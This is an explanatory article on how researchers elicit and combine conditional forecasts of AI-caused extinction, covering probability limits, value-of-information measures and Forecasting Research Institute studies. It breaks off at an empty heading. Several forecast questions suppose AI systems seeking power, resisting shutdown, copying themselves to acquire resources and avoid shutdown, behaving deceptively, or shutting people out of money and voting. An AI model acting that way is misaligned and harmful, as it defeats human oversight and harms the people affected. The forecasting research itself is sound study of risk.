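# Eliciting and combining conditional forecasts of AI risk

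## Conditional and comparative judgements of risk, and the rules they should obey

Forecasts of AI risk are probabilities that people give for serious harm from artificial intelligence, with human extinction as the extreme case. The best known are single probabilities for one distant outcome, often called "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how such numbers (10%, 20%, sometimes far higher) reached lawmakers, investors and a mass audience in September 2026. Researchers who study these forecasts usually also ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of the outcome given that some earlier event happens. They ask for comparative judgements too, which state that one risk is greater than another, or how many times greater, without giving a probability for either.

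From here on, U, for "ultimate question", is the distant outcome the forecaster cares about, such as human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The letter c, for "condition", is an earlier event, capability or policy that the forecaster assumes. P(U) is the unconditional forecast, which takes every possibility about c into account, and P(U|c) is the conditional forecast, read as "the probability of U given c".

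### Why one number is not enough

The first difficulty is that long-range forecasts take decades to check. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked about human extinction due to AI by 2100, which they counted as the world population falling below 5,000. Nobody can confirm a forecast of "no" before 2100, and hardly anyone would be left to confirm a "yes". The forecasting platform Metaculus hosts ten questions from the study, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives 1 July 2100 as the end date of the series. But many of the earlier events can be checked within years. McCaslin and colleagues compare this to climate change, where someone who wants to know whether it will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100 cannot wait for the answer, but learning the average global temperature in 2040 would remove part of the uncertainty.

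The second difficulty is the size of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which builds on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs many of the studies in this area. It mostly questions superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, and domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject whatever their forecasting record. In FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a follow-up with people picked because they disagreed. The two sides' final medians for a somewhat broader existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, which differ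 by a factor of more than 160.

Track records so far give little reason to prefer either the experts' or the superforecasters' figure for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) convened 169 people for its 2022 tournament, but FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them only on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on those questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The term "expert" also needs some care, because McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through recommendations from funders and their own networks, and did not claim that they were representative.

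We can't tell from 20% and 0.12% alone whether the two groups expect different events in the next decade or expect the same events and interpret them differently. Conditional questions separate these cases. If two people give c the same probability but differ on P(U|c), they disagree about what c means for the outcome. If they differ on P(c) but agree on P(U|c), their disagreement is about whether c will happen, which a few years may settle. Molly (2025) makes a similar case for the method in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, arguing that when a market cannot converge on decent forecasts, as with very long-run questions or disruptive technology, the useful thing to learn from informed people is the model behind their number.

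### Conditional probability, odds and two kinds of relative risk

Take an invented forecaster, Ana, and let c be some warning event in the next few years. Ana says that P(U) = 10%, P(c) = 20% and P(U|c) = 30%. Picture 1,000 possible futures, all equally likely in her view. The warning event happens in 200 of them. Of those 200, 30% end in U, which makes 60. The conditional probability is the share of c-futures that end in U:

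P(U|c) = P(U and c) / P(c) = 60 / 200 = 30%.

The definition requires P(c) to be above zero and does not refer to causes. Ana's 30% is the probability she would assign on learning that c had happened, which may differ from the probability she would assign if somebody brought c about on purpose. This difference matters a good deal for policy questions. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit their interviewees to causal links, and one of their results shows why the distinction matters. When superforecasters assumed that no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) would exist by 2070, they lowered their estimates of extinction risk, on average to 0.8 times the original level. The researchers guess that respondents took the condition as a sign that no AGI of any kind would exist.

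Odds express a probability p as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). Ana's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and her 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal for small risks but diverge as the risk grows. A probability of 60% cannot be doubled, but doubling its odds from 1.5 to 3 gives a probability of 75%.

"Relative risk" has two meanings, and mixing them up can change an answer by a factor of two or more. McCaslin and colleagues divide the conditional forecast by the unconditional one:

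relative risk = P(U|c) / P(U).

For Ana this ratio is 30/10 = 3. They illustrate the ratio with a made-up vaccine, where a person known to be vaccinated is half as likely to catch the disease as a person whose vaccination status is unknown. An epidemiologist would normally compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, and so divide by P(U|not-c), the risk if c does not happen. Ana has not stated that number, but it follows from her answers. Of her 1,000 futures, 100 end in U, and c happens in 60 of those. The other 40 are among the 800 futures without c, so P(U|not-c) = 40/800 = 5%, and the epidemiologist's ratio is 30/5 = 6.

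If r is the ratio that FRI uses and R is the epidemiologist's, then r = R / (P(c)·R + 1 − P(c)). With Ana's figures, r = 6 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 3. Dividing R by r gives 1 + P(c)·(R − 1), so the two ratios are nearly equal only when P(c)·(R − 1) is close to zero. This happens when c hardly changes the risk, or when c is very unlikely and its effect is not huge. Below, "relative risk" has FRI's meaning unless otherwise stated.

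Some published ratios fit neither definition. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave its panel two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. FRI calls this a fivefold increase. If c is rapid progress, the 2% is not P(U|not-c), because not-c also includes middling progress, and it is not P(U), which covers every scenario. Converting the fivefold ratio into either kind of relative risk would require probabilities for all the scenarios.

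In the same survey, FRI also asked about a catastrophe of that size from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. FRI calculated these shares from each person's two probabilities. A person could also estimate the share directly, without putting a number on either catastrophe, and that would be a comparative judgement in the strict sense. Such judgements have their own rules. An AI catastrophe is one kind of catastrophe, so its share cannot exceed 100%, and a person who ranks A above B and B above C has to rank A above C.

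### The total-probability rule and its limits

Every future in which U happens either contains c or does not. So

P(U) = P(U and c) + P(U and not-c),

and since P(U and c) = P(c)P(U|c), and likewise for not-c,

**P(U) = P(c)P(U|c) + P(not-c)P(U|not-c).**

The unconditional forecast is thus a weighted average of the two conditional ones, and the weights are the forecaster's own probabilities for c and not-c. Rosenberg and colleagues give two worked examples that obey this rule. A concerned forecaster who puts P(U) at 25% considers a condition with P(c) = 20%, P(U|c) = 6.2% and P(U|not-c) = 29.7%, and 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 comes to 25.0. A sceptic who puts P(U) at 1% considers a condition that is also 20% likely, with P(U|c) = 3.37% and P(U|not-c) = 0.41%, and the weighted average is 1.0. (The sceptic's relative risk is 3.4 in FRI's sense and 8.2 in the epidemiologist's.) Both sets of forecasts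 obey the rule although one forecaster's risk is 25 times the other's, so obeying it is not evidence that a forecast is right.

Four quantities and one equation leave three free choices. A researcher who asks for three can calculate the fourth, as with Ana. But the result has to be a possible probability, and this is where the limits come from. P(U|not-c) cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. Putting those two extremes into the rule gives

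P(c)P(U|c) ≤ P(U) ≤ P(c)P(U|c) + 1 − P(c).

Ana's 10% is consistent with her other answers because it falls between the lower limit of 6% and the upper limit of 86%. The lower limit matters more in practice. McCaslin and colleagues tested their respondents' answers against it and asked for a revision when an answer failed. They require P(U) to be strictly greater than the limit, but the exact rule is "at least", since a forecaster who thinks U can happen only by way of c will have a P(U) equal to the limit. They do not mention testing the upper limit. This probably made little difference, because an answer can break that limit only if P(U) is larger than 1 − P(c), so a forecaster at 10% would need a condition more than 90% likely. A pessimist could break it more easily. Someone who is 80% sure of a safeguard that would bring the risk down to 20% has an upper limit of 16% + 20% = 36%, so they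 cannot consistently put U at 50%.

Dividing the lower limit by P(c)P(U) gives a cap on relative risk:

P(U|c) / P(U) ≤ 1 / P(c).

An event c with a 20% chance can multiply the risk of U by at most 5, and an event with a 50% chance by at most 2. By the definition of conditional probability, P(U|c)/P(U) equals P(c|U)/P(c). Since P(c|U), the share of U-futures that contain c, is at most 1, the ratio is at most 1/P(c). A forecaster reaches this cap exactly when U happens only if c does. The epidemiologist's ratio, P(U|c)/P(U|not-c), has no such cap, because P(U|not-c) can be arbitrarily close to zero.

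The cap also means that someone with a low forecast can consider a mild warning likely, but not one that would raise the forecast sharply. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a forecaster called Adeeb whose P(U) is one in a million. He can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that would raise his forecast to 0.1%. Likewise, a superforecaster at 0.25%, the group's average in their main survey, can give at most a 2.5% chance to an event that would raise the forecast to 10%.

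One real respondent, a superforecaster, came fairly close to the cap. They gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, the vote, the internet or free movement, and said that this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold. The answer is possible, since the cap for a 0.5% condition is a 200-fold increase, and McCaslin and colleagues judged it genuine, although it looks like a slip of the decimal point. It implies that half of the respondent's 0.1% risk of extinction comes from cases where the condition is met.

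The limits apply to one person's answers at one time, and averages across people can break them even if no individual's answers do. The eight superforecasters gave this condition a mean probability of 16%, which would limit a single person's relative risk to about 6 (1/0.16), but their mean relative risk was 13.4. The mean was that high because the same respondent combined a tiny probability with a factor of 100. The other seven gave the condition a probability of 18% on average, and assuming it occurred hardly changed their estimates of the risk.

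### Incoherent answers and incomplete answers

Two more invented forecasters get the same questions as Ana. Ben puts U at 1%, c at 10% and U given c at 20%. Chloe will not give a probability for U. She says only that c has a 40% chance and would at least double the risk.

| | P(U) | P(c) | P(U\|c) | Implied P(U\|not-c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Ben | 1% | 10% | 20% | below zero: impossible |
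| Chloe | not stated | 40% | at least 2 × P(U) | not fixed |

Ben's answers are incoherent, meaning that they cannot all be true together. He gives c a probability of 10% and U a probability of 20% if c happens, so P(U) must be at least 2%, twice the 1% he gave. His relative risk is 20, above the cap of 10. Each of the three numbers is reasonable by itself, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which one is wrong. He may have set P(U) too low, or overestimated either the probability of c or its effect, and he has to choose which to revise.

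Chloe's answers are incomplete but not contradictory. They fit a P(U) of 1% with a P(U|c) of 2%, a P(U) of 10% with a P(U|c) of 20%, and countless other pairs. They still restrict the possibilities, and working out how much requires methods that handle ranges and gaps. Her answers could have been incoherent even without a value for P(U). With P(c) at 40%, P(U|c) can be at most 2.5 times P(U), so if she had said that c would triple her present overall risk, no value of P(U) could have made that true. She could coherently have said that the risk with c is three times the risk without c, which is the comparison epidemiologists make.

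Some contradictions appear only when the researcher asks for all four numbers. Suppose that a forecaster with Ana's three answers also put P(U|not-c) at 9%. Every limit would hold, but the weighted average of the conditionals would be 13.2%, while the forecaster's stated P(U) is 10%. Molly describes a similar case, in which a person says 10% for U without much thought, then considers a related event and its consequences, and gives conditionals that combine to 13%. Molly treats the mismatch as information, because thinking about the event changed the person's mind about U, and measures a question's importance in a way that doesn't require the answers to agree. This reading is fair when the first number was a guess, but it helps less with Ben, whose answers, taken at face value, imply a negative probability.

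Incomplete answers are common in actual studies, often because of the studies' design. One of the 24 people whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed would say only that the risk was above 0.1% and below 50%. The researchers asked interviewees for P(U) and P(U|c) but not for the probability of the condition, P(c), though they told them to pick events at least 10% likely. In their guide to the procedure, they write, "In retrospect, we also should have asked for P(c)!" They did ask for it in their later surveys.

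## Finding the events that would change a forecaster's mind

If Ana would put the risk at 10% whether or not c happened, asking her for P(U|c) adds nothing. FRI has tried two ways of finding events that would change a forecast. In one study, researchers interviewed people separately about what would change their minds. In the other, people who disagreed spent eight weeks looking for such events together. Most of the forecasts in both studies date from 2023, so the methods now deserve more attention than the numbers.

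### The interview, step by step

McCaslin and colleagues' interview produces what they call a conditional tree. This diagram starts from a person's current P(U), branches on whether some event happens in the next few years, branches again on a later event, and ends each path with a revised probability of U. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters one-to-one, for about an hour each. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

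After a short explanation, the interviewer asked for P(U). The published script includes instructions to press for a single rough number and to watch for conditions hidden in the answer. For example, "disaster is very probable if we do nothing" is a conditional forecast, but the later steps need an unconditional one as a baseline. The interviewer then asked what forces would raise or lower the risk over the coming decades, which helped people warm up.

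The interviewer then named a date, usually 2030, and asked what event by then would raise the interviewee's P(U) the most. The interviewee had to consider the event at least 10% likely. After five or ten minutes of brainstorming, the interviewer read the list back and asked for the best candidate. Interviewees could join several candidates with "and" or "or", as long as the result was still a yes/no question. They added some detail and gave P(U|c), the probability they would assign to U if the event had happened by that date. The interviewer added the event and the new probability to a diagram on a shared screen, then repeated the steps for a later date and, if time allowed, for a third. If an interviewee's P(U) was already very high, the interviewer could ask for events that would lower it.

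The 10% floor was meant to exclude events that would transform a forecast but will almost certainly never happen, since these are poor things to watch for. It only partly worked, as interviewees still leaned towards dramatic, improbable events. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their technique encouraged this. They also wonder whether the floor was too low, since people may choose events with probabilities near whatever figure they hear.

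The interviews had other problems. The default dates (2030, 2050 and 2070) were too late for interviewees who expected advanced AI soon, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own dates. The hour was often too short for all the planned questions. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and sometimes the team could not turn what they said into a question. Because the interviewers did not ask for P(c), nobody could calculate from the interviews alone how much a given event ought to matter.

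The researchers had hoped for a balance of high and low estimates, but 13 of the 21 experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 above 10% and only one put it below 1%. They chose the three superforecasters partly to make up for this. Most of the events in the study are still ones that people worried about AI think of.

### From notes to questions

Few interviewees described an event precisely enough to determine later whether it had happened, so a separate team turned the descriptions into precise questions. For each event, the team drafted several versions and assessed how much of the original idea each one kept, how easy it would be to check, and in which cases its wording would give the wrong answer. They also changed a question's thresholds when one answer looked almost certain.

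One interviewee described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives, for instance by putting them on a blacklist, and society responds badly. The finished question resolves "yes" if any one of five numerical tests is met by 2030. Two of the tests are whether AI systems freeze the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year and whether they keep 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question omits society's bad response, which was part of what alarmed the interviewee. Forecasters therefore have to guess how society would react, and that guess can raise or lower P(U|c).

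The interviews yielded 75 questions by FRI's count, although the appendix marks several as unfinished. More than half are at least partly about the growth of AI capabilities or investment.

### A quick screen that did not predict much

At 20 minutes each, 75 questions would have taken every respondent 25 hours. McCaslin and colleagues therefore began with a screening round in which eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, giving P(c) and P(U|c). Experts' time was harder to get, so five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well ranked the questions as they thought the experts would.

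The longer survey had 13 questions: 11 from the interviews and two popular ones from Metaculus. To check the screening, the researchers had drawn two of the 11 at random from the bottom half of both rankings. The same eight superforecasters answered all 13 questions and were prompted to revise any answer that broke the lower limit on P(U). Eleven experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random, so each question received only four to six expert ratings.

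For the questions with a 2030 deadline, the superforecasters' scores in the one-minute round were almost unrelated to their scores in the longer survey, with a correlation of 0.03. In the one-minute round, none of them thought that growth in deep-learning revenue would be informative about extinction, but in the longer survey that question ranked second among those for 2030. Their answers to the questions with later deadlines were more consistent, and five of the eight gave closely matching scores in both rounds.

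The stand-ins did worse, and their ratings of the 2030 questions correlated negatively with the actual experts' ratings. One of the two randomly drawn questions, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, came second in the experts' ranking for 2030. McCaslin and colleagues accept that many of the questions they discarded might have scored better with these experts than the ones they kept.

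A follow-up survey brought back two questions that the screen had rejected, and one of them received the superforecasters' highest score. This is probably because the screen ranked questions by the median of the superforecasters' answers, while the final results use the mean. A question that one person finds hugely informative and everyone else finds useless will have a low median but a high mean.

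### Value of information

The scores in both rounds measure value of information (VOI), which is how far a forecaster expects learning whether c happened to move their forecast of U. A large change counts for little if the event is very unlikely. FRI measures the size of a change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes/no event, the divergence between an old forecast p and a new forecast q is

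KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

KL(q‖p) is zero when the forecasts p and q are equal and grows as they move further apart. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If q is the right forecast, KL(q‖p) is also how much more they can expect to score by reporting q than by sticking to p.

The forecaster doesn't yet know whether c will happen, so VOI averages the two possible changes, using the forecaster's own probabilities as weights:

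**VOI = P(c)·KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not-c)·KL(P(U|not-c)‖P(U)).**

Ana's P(U) is 10%, and she would move to 30% if the warning event happened and to 5% if it did not. The move to 30% gives 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9), which is about 0.154. The move to 5% gives about 0.017. She thinks the event 20% likely, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 ≈ 0.044.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. About 70% of the total comes from the case where the event happens, although Ana thinks that case is only a quarter as likely as the other.

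A figure of 0.044 nats means little without something to compare it with. The most informative thing Ana could learn is whether U itself will happen. The value of learning that equals the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)).

The entropy of Ana's forecast is 0.325 nats, so learning whether the warning event happened would give her 0.044/0.325, or 13.6%, of the most she could learn. The FRI studies report this share as the "percentage of maximum VOI" because raw VOI penalises people with low forecasts. For somebody at 1%, learning the outcome itself would give at most 0.056 nats, not much more than Ana gets from learning about one warning event.

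Molly has published short code for the same quantity under its other name, mutual information. The code uses base-10 logarithms but labels the results as bits, so its raw numbers are too small by a factor of 3.3. The share of the maximum is unaffected as long as the entropy uses the same base. The code also accepts answers that contradict each other. One forecaster in the previous section gave conditional forecasts that implied 13.2% instead of the stated 10%. For that forecaster, the formula gives 0.031 nats, but about a sixth of that is the divergence between those two figures, which would be there even if nobody ever learned whether the event happened.

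### What the two groups found informative

The table gives the mean share of the maximum for some of the questions that McCaslin and colleagues tested.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
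| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AGI exists that is both capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
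| AI systems buy goods and services on their own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Superforecasters seem to want to see actual harm before they change their minds, while experts learn more from whether anyone has managed to align a capable system. The evidence for this is weak because there were so few raters, and McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions within either group after correcting for the number of comparisons.

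A firmer pattern is that the experts' questions for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, against 0.63% for those with a 2030 deadline (p = .043). The difference remained after removing any single question or respondent. This is awkward for the whole approach, because the reason for asking about earlier events is that people can check them soon, and the experts expected to learn little from the earliest ones.

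The means can also depend heavily on one person. The superforecaster with the hundredfold update, described in the previous section, accounts for most of the 3.55% in the second row. For that person's answers (a 0.5% event that would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%), the formula gives a VOI of about 0.0020 nats out of a possible 0.0079, or 25% of the maximum. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. FRI's researchers defend using the mean because an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That may be so, but this person's answers changed a lot between rounds. In the one-minute round two months earlier, their answers to the same question had produced a score of 1.8%.

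### The comparison with forecasting platforms

The interviews were expensive, so they are worthwhile only if they produce better questions than people already ask for free. McCaslin and colleagues collected ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and another platform, Manifold Markets, and had the superforecasters rate these as well. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The question with the most traders on Manifold (1,023) was about AI-made movies and scored 0.00%.

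The result for 2030 holds without the one extreme answer. If the score for the second event in the table falls from 3.55% to 0.5%, the average for the interview questions drops from about 1.2% to 0.8%, which is still roughly six times the platform average. Selection cannot have helped the interview questions much either. They had been screened for informativeness, while the platform questions had only been popular, but the screen predicted later scores badly for 2030.

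A more serious limit is that only seven or eight superforecasters, all sceptics, rated the full set of platform questions. The experts saw just two of them, and ranked the one about machines matching human intelligence by 2040 third out of 13. So the factor of nine reflects what sceptics find informative, and it might well be smaller with a larger group of worried experts. A large gap is also to be expected because only one of the two sets of questions was designed to be informative. People on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge.

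The interviews clearly changed which topics the questions covered. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the category labels in the interview set and 7% in the platform set, while alignment made up 20% and 12%. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that anyone repeating the exercise use shorter interviews and aim for only one or two finished questions from each. Language models might do some of the work. At a 2023 forecasting event, Molly and a colleague had half the participants write questions and the other half judge them, mixed with questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, without saying which were which. On average, the judges found the model's questions more informative. Molly points out that the tournament was very small, and the published FRI work doesn't yet include a more rigorous repeat.

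### Searching together

In April and May 2023, FRI tried the second approach, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues reported on it in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed article, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The project had 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Here U was existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

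The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median member of the concerned group 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", events by 2030 whose outcome would change their forecasts of U. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four of the most promising went on to a longer round, with about an hour for each question.

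The two groups stayed far apart. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explains little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

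Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and being able to summarise an argument is fairly weak evidence of understanding it. But after 80 hours, a lack of exposure to the other side's arguments is an unlikely explanation.

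### How much disagreement would a question remove?

VOI concerns one person. To find questions that might bring two people together, FRI uses value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which a question's answer should reduce the disagreement between them. McCaslin and colleagues define the disagreement between forecasters a and b as the divergence in both directions, since nobody knows who is right:

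D = KL(P_a(U)‖P_b(U)) + KL(P_b(U)‖P_a(U)).

Calculate D for the two people's present forecasts, for their forecasts if c happens, and for their forecasts if it does not. Then

**VOD = D(now) − [w·D(if c) + (1 − w)·D(if not-c)],**

where w is a compromise between their two probabilities for c (the geometric mean of the odds). A positive value means that the answer should bring them closer together, and a negative value means that it should drive them apart.

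Suppose Ana compares forecasts with Dan, an invented sceptic. Dan puts U at 1% and gives the warning event a 5% chance. He would move to 10% if it happened, which leaves him at about 0.5% if it did not. Their compromise probability for the event is 10.3%. D is 0.216 now, and would be 0.270 if the event happened and 0.103 if it did not, for an expected value of 0.120. Learning the answer should therefore reduce their disagreement by 0.096, or 44%, on average. The disagreement shrinks if the warning does not appear, because Ana comes down towards Dan, but grows if it does.

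The effects in the actual study were far smaller. The best near-term question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of 5.35%.

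Small numbers are to be expected here because a question can narrow the expected gap between two people only if they disagree about how likely the event is. By the total-probability rule, each person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability they give each answer, average to their present forecast. If Ana and Dan gave the event the same probability, their expected gap after the answer would therefore stay at nine percentage points, or be larger if one of the answers would make Dan the more worried of the two. In FRI's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments but disagreed about extinction. Questions about the near term can do little to narrow the expected gap between people like that.

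A question with low VOD can still have substantial VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for at least half the participants in each group, some near-term question was worth 5–10% or more of what an oracle could tell them about U. Their two worked examples from the previous section come to 5.2% for the concerned forecaster and 9.5% for the sceptic. The concerned participants' top questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power, so settling one group's main uncertainty would often leave the other group's forecasts unchanged. But the question of whether their own peers would change their minds ranked high for both groups.

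Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. For a broad set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median forecast was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics, which is close given how widely they disagreed about this century. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other species after humans arrived.

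### When people carve up the future differently

Molly Hickman, who worked on both FRI studies, has since objected to the method. People who disagree often think in different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand the world, and a shared list of questions makes both sides use the same ones. In her example, Arjun thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general, so once he learns how a government handled crisis A, he learns almost nothing new from the answer about crisis B. Bernice treats the two crises as separate matters and needs both answers. Asking each of them about one crisis at a time would not reveal this difference. Hickman suggests letting each person build a tree and then having them forecast on each other's.

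Worried and sceptical forecasters can interpret the same question differently, which Rosenberg and colleagues offer as one possible reason for their small effects. Asked to assume that an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine a system fighting off governments, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless that technically meets the question's criteria. The METR question has this problem. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether "avoiding being deactivated" meant setting up spare copies with several cloud providers or breaking into secured private computing clusters. The reader thought breaking into clusters would be much harder than meeting the question's other criteria.

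The two FRI studies also got opposite results about warning shots. In the interview study, experts who assumed that AI had shut many people out of ordinary life raised their forecast of extinction by a factor of 1.9 on average. Another reader wondered why, since a scare might also make governments act. FRI replied that only a handful of experts had answered and that this kind of harm might not provoke a useful reaction. It added that the concerned participants in the other study would have become less worried after a series of warning shots involving deaths or heavy damage. The two results are compatible if the experts had different public reactions in mind, but the questions did not cover the reaction.

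Both studies took their questions from the participants, which partly answers the objection that FRI imposed its own concepts. In the first study, the superforecasters forecast on events proposed mostly by worried experts. This is close to what Molly suggested, but the experts never got a comparable set of trees from the sceptics. The interviewers tried asking people to rank other interviewees' events but dropped this because it took too long. Forecasters also need some questions in common, because two people who never forecast the same event cannot find out which of them was right about it.

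Overlap between questions is a harder problem, because it means their VOI scores can't be added up. If two events always happen together, each might be worth 10% of the maximum and the pair still only 10%. McCaslin and colleagues addressed this by asking seven superforecasters about every combination of four high-scoring events. On average, their P(U) would be 10.7 times its current level if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did. But four yes/no events make 16 combinations, and ten would make 1,024, so this method works only for very small trees. The exercise may also have changed the forecasts. The group's average P(U) was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey, largely because two people had roughly quadrupled their forecasts. The researchers can't say whether this was caused by events in the intervening months or by the effort of thinking through the scenarios.

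### What the 2030 deadlines can settle

McCaslin and colleagues suggest questioning the participants again once the near-term questions have resolved, to see whether they change their forecasts of U as they said they would. Most of the questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. The question about deep learning revenue is an exception. It could resolve "no" before the deadline, after a single two-year period without a doubling, unless one of the four market-research firms named in the question reported otherwise.

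The bar for a "yes" also varies a great deal. To count as shutting people out of ordinary life, AI systems would have to restrict several per cent of some country's population, in most cases for months or a year. For the question about deceptive AI, the answer is "yes" if one of the top laboratories publicly reports that a state-of-the-art system of its own behaved deceptively. A paragraph in a safety report could be enough, even if nobody had been harmed. The superforecasters said on average that a "yes" to this question would make them 3.2 times as worried about extinction, but they probably did not have such a paragraph in mind.

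## Wording the question and the answer scale

When FRI changed the answer scale in a survey of the public, the median forecast of extinction caused by AI changed by a factor of 600,000, whereas eight weeks of debate hardly changed the forecasts in FRI's adversarial collaboration. Few wording choices have as large an effect as that change of scale, but several affect forecasts enough that they are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers asked for them.

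### Percentages or "1 in X"

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), FRI's report on the 2022 tournament, describes both public surveys. In the first, 912 college graduates answered in percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed respondents from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was 600,000 times smaller than the 2% in the first survey.

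FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The examples may have served as reference points, because anyone who thinks AI extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president has to write a number above 10 million. The percentage format probably affects answers too. People mostly see percentages in connection with things like elections, and someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. Testing both formats with and without the examples would separate the two effects. Until someone does, neither median is a good measure of what the public believes.

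The experiment did not include experts or superforecasters, who would probably move less, since many of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

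Researchers who want conditional forecasts should at least collect the conditional and unconditional probabilities on the same scale. If a survey collected P(U) as "1 in X" and P(U|c) as a percentage, the relative risk could come out in the hundreds of thousands for a condition that made no difference. FRI's experiment did not include conditionals, so it does not show whether the ratio between a person's forecasts is more stable than the forecasts themselves. Few people can picture a percentage as small as 0.0003%, while "1 in X" is awkward for high probabilities, such as "1 in 1.67" for 60%. An online form can accept an answer in either format and immediately show the respondent the equivalent in the other.

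### A date or a probability

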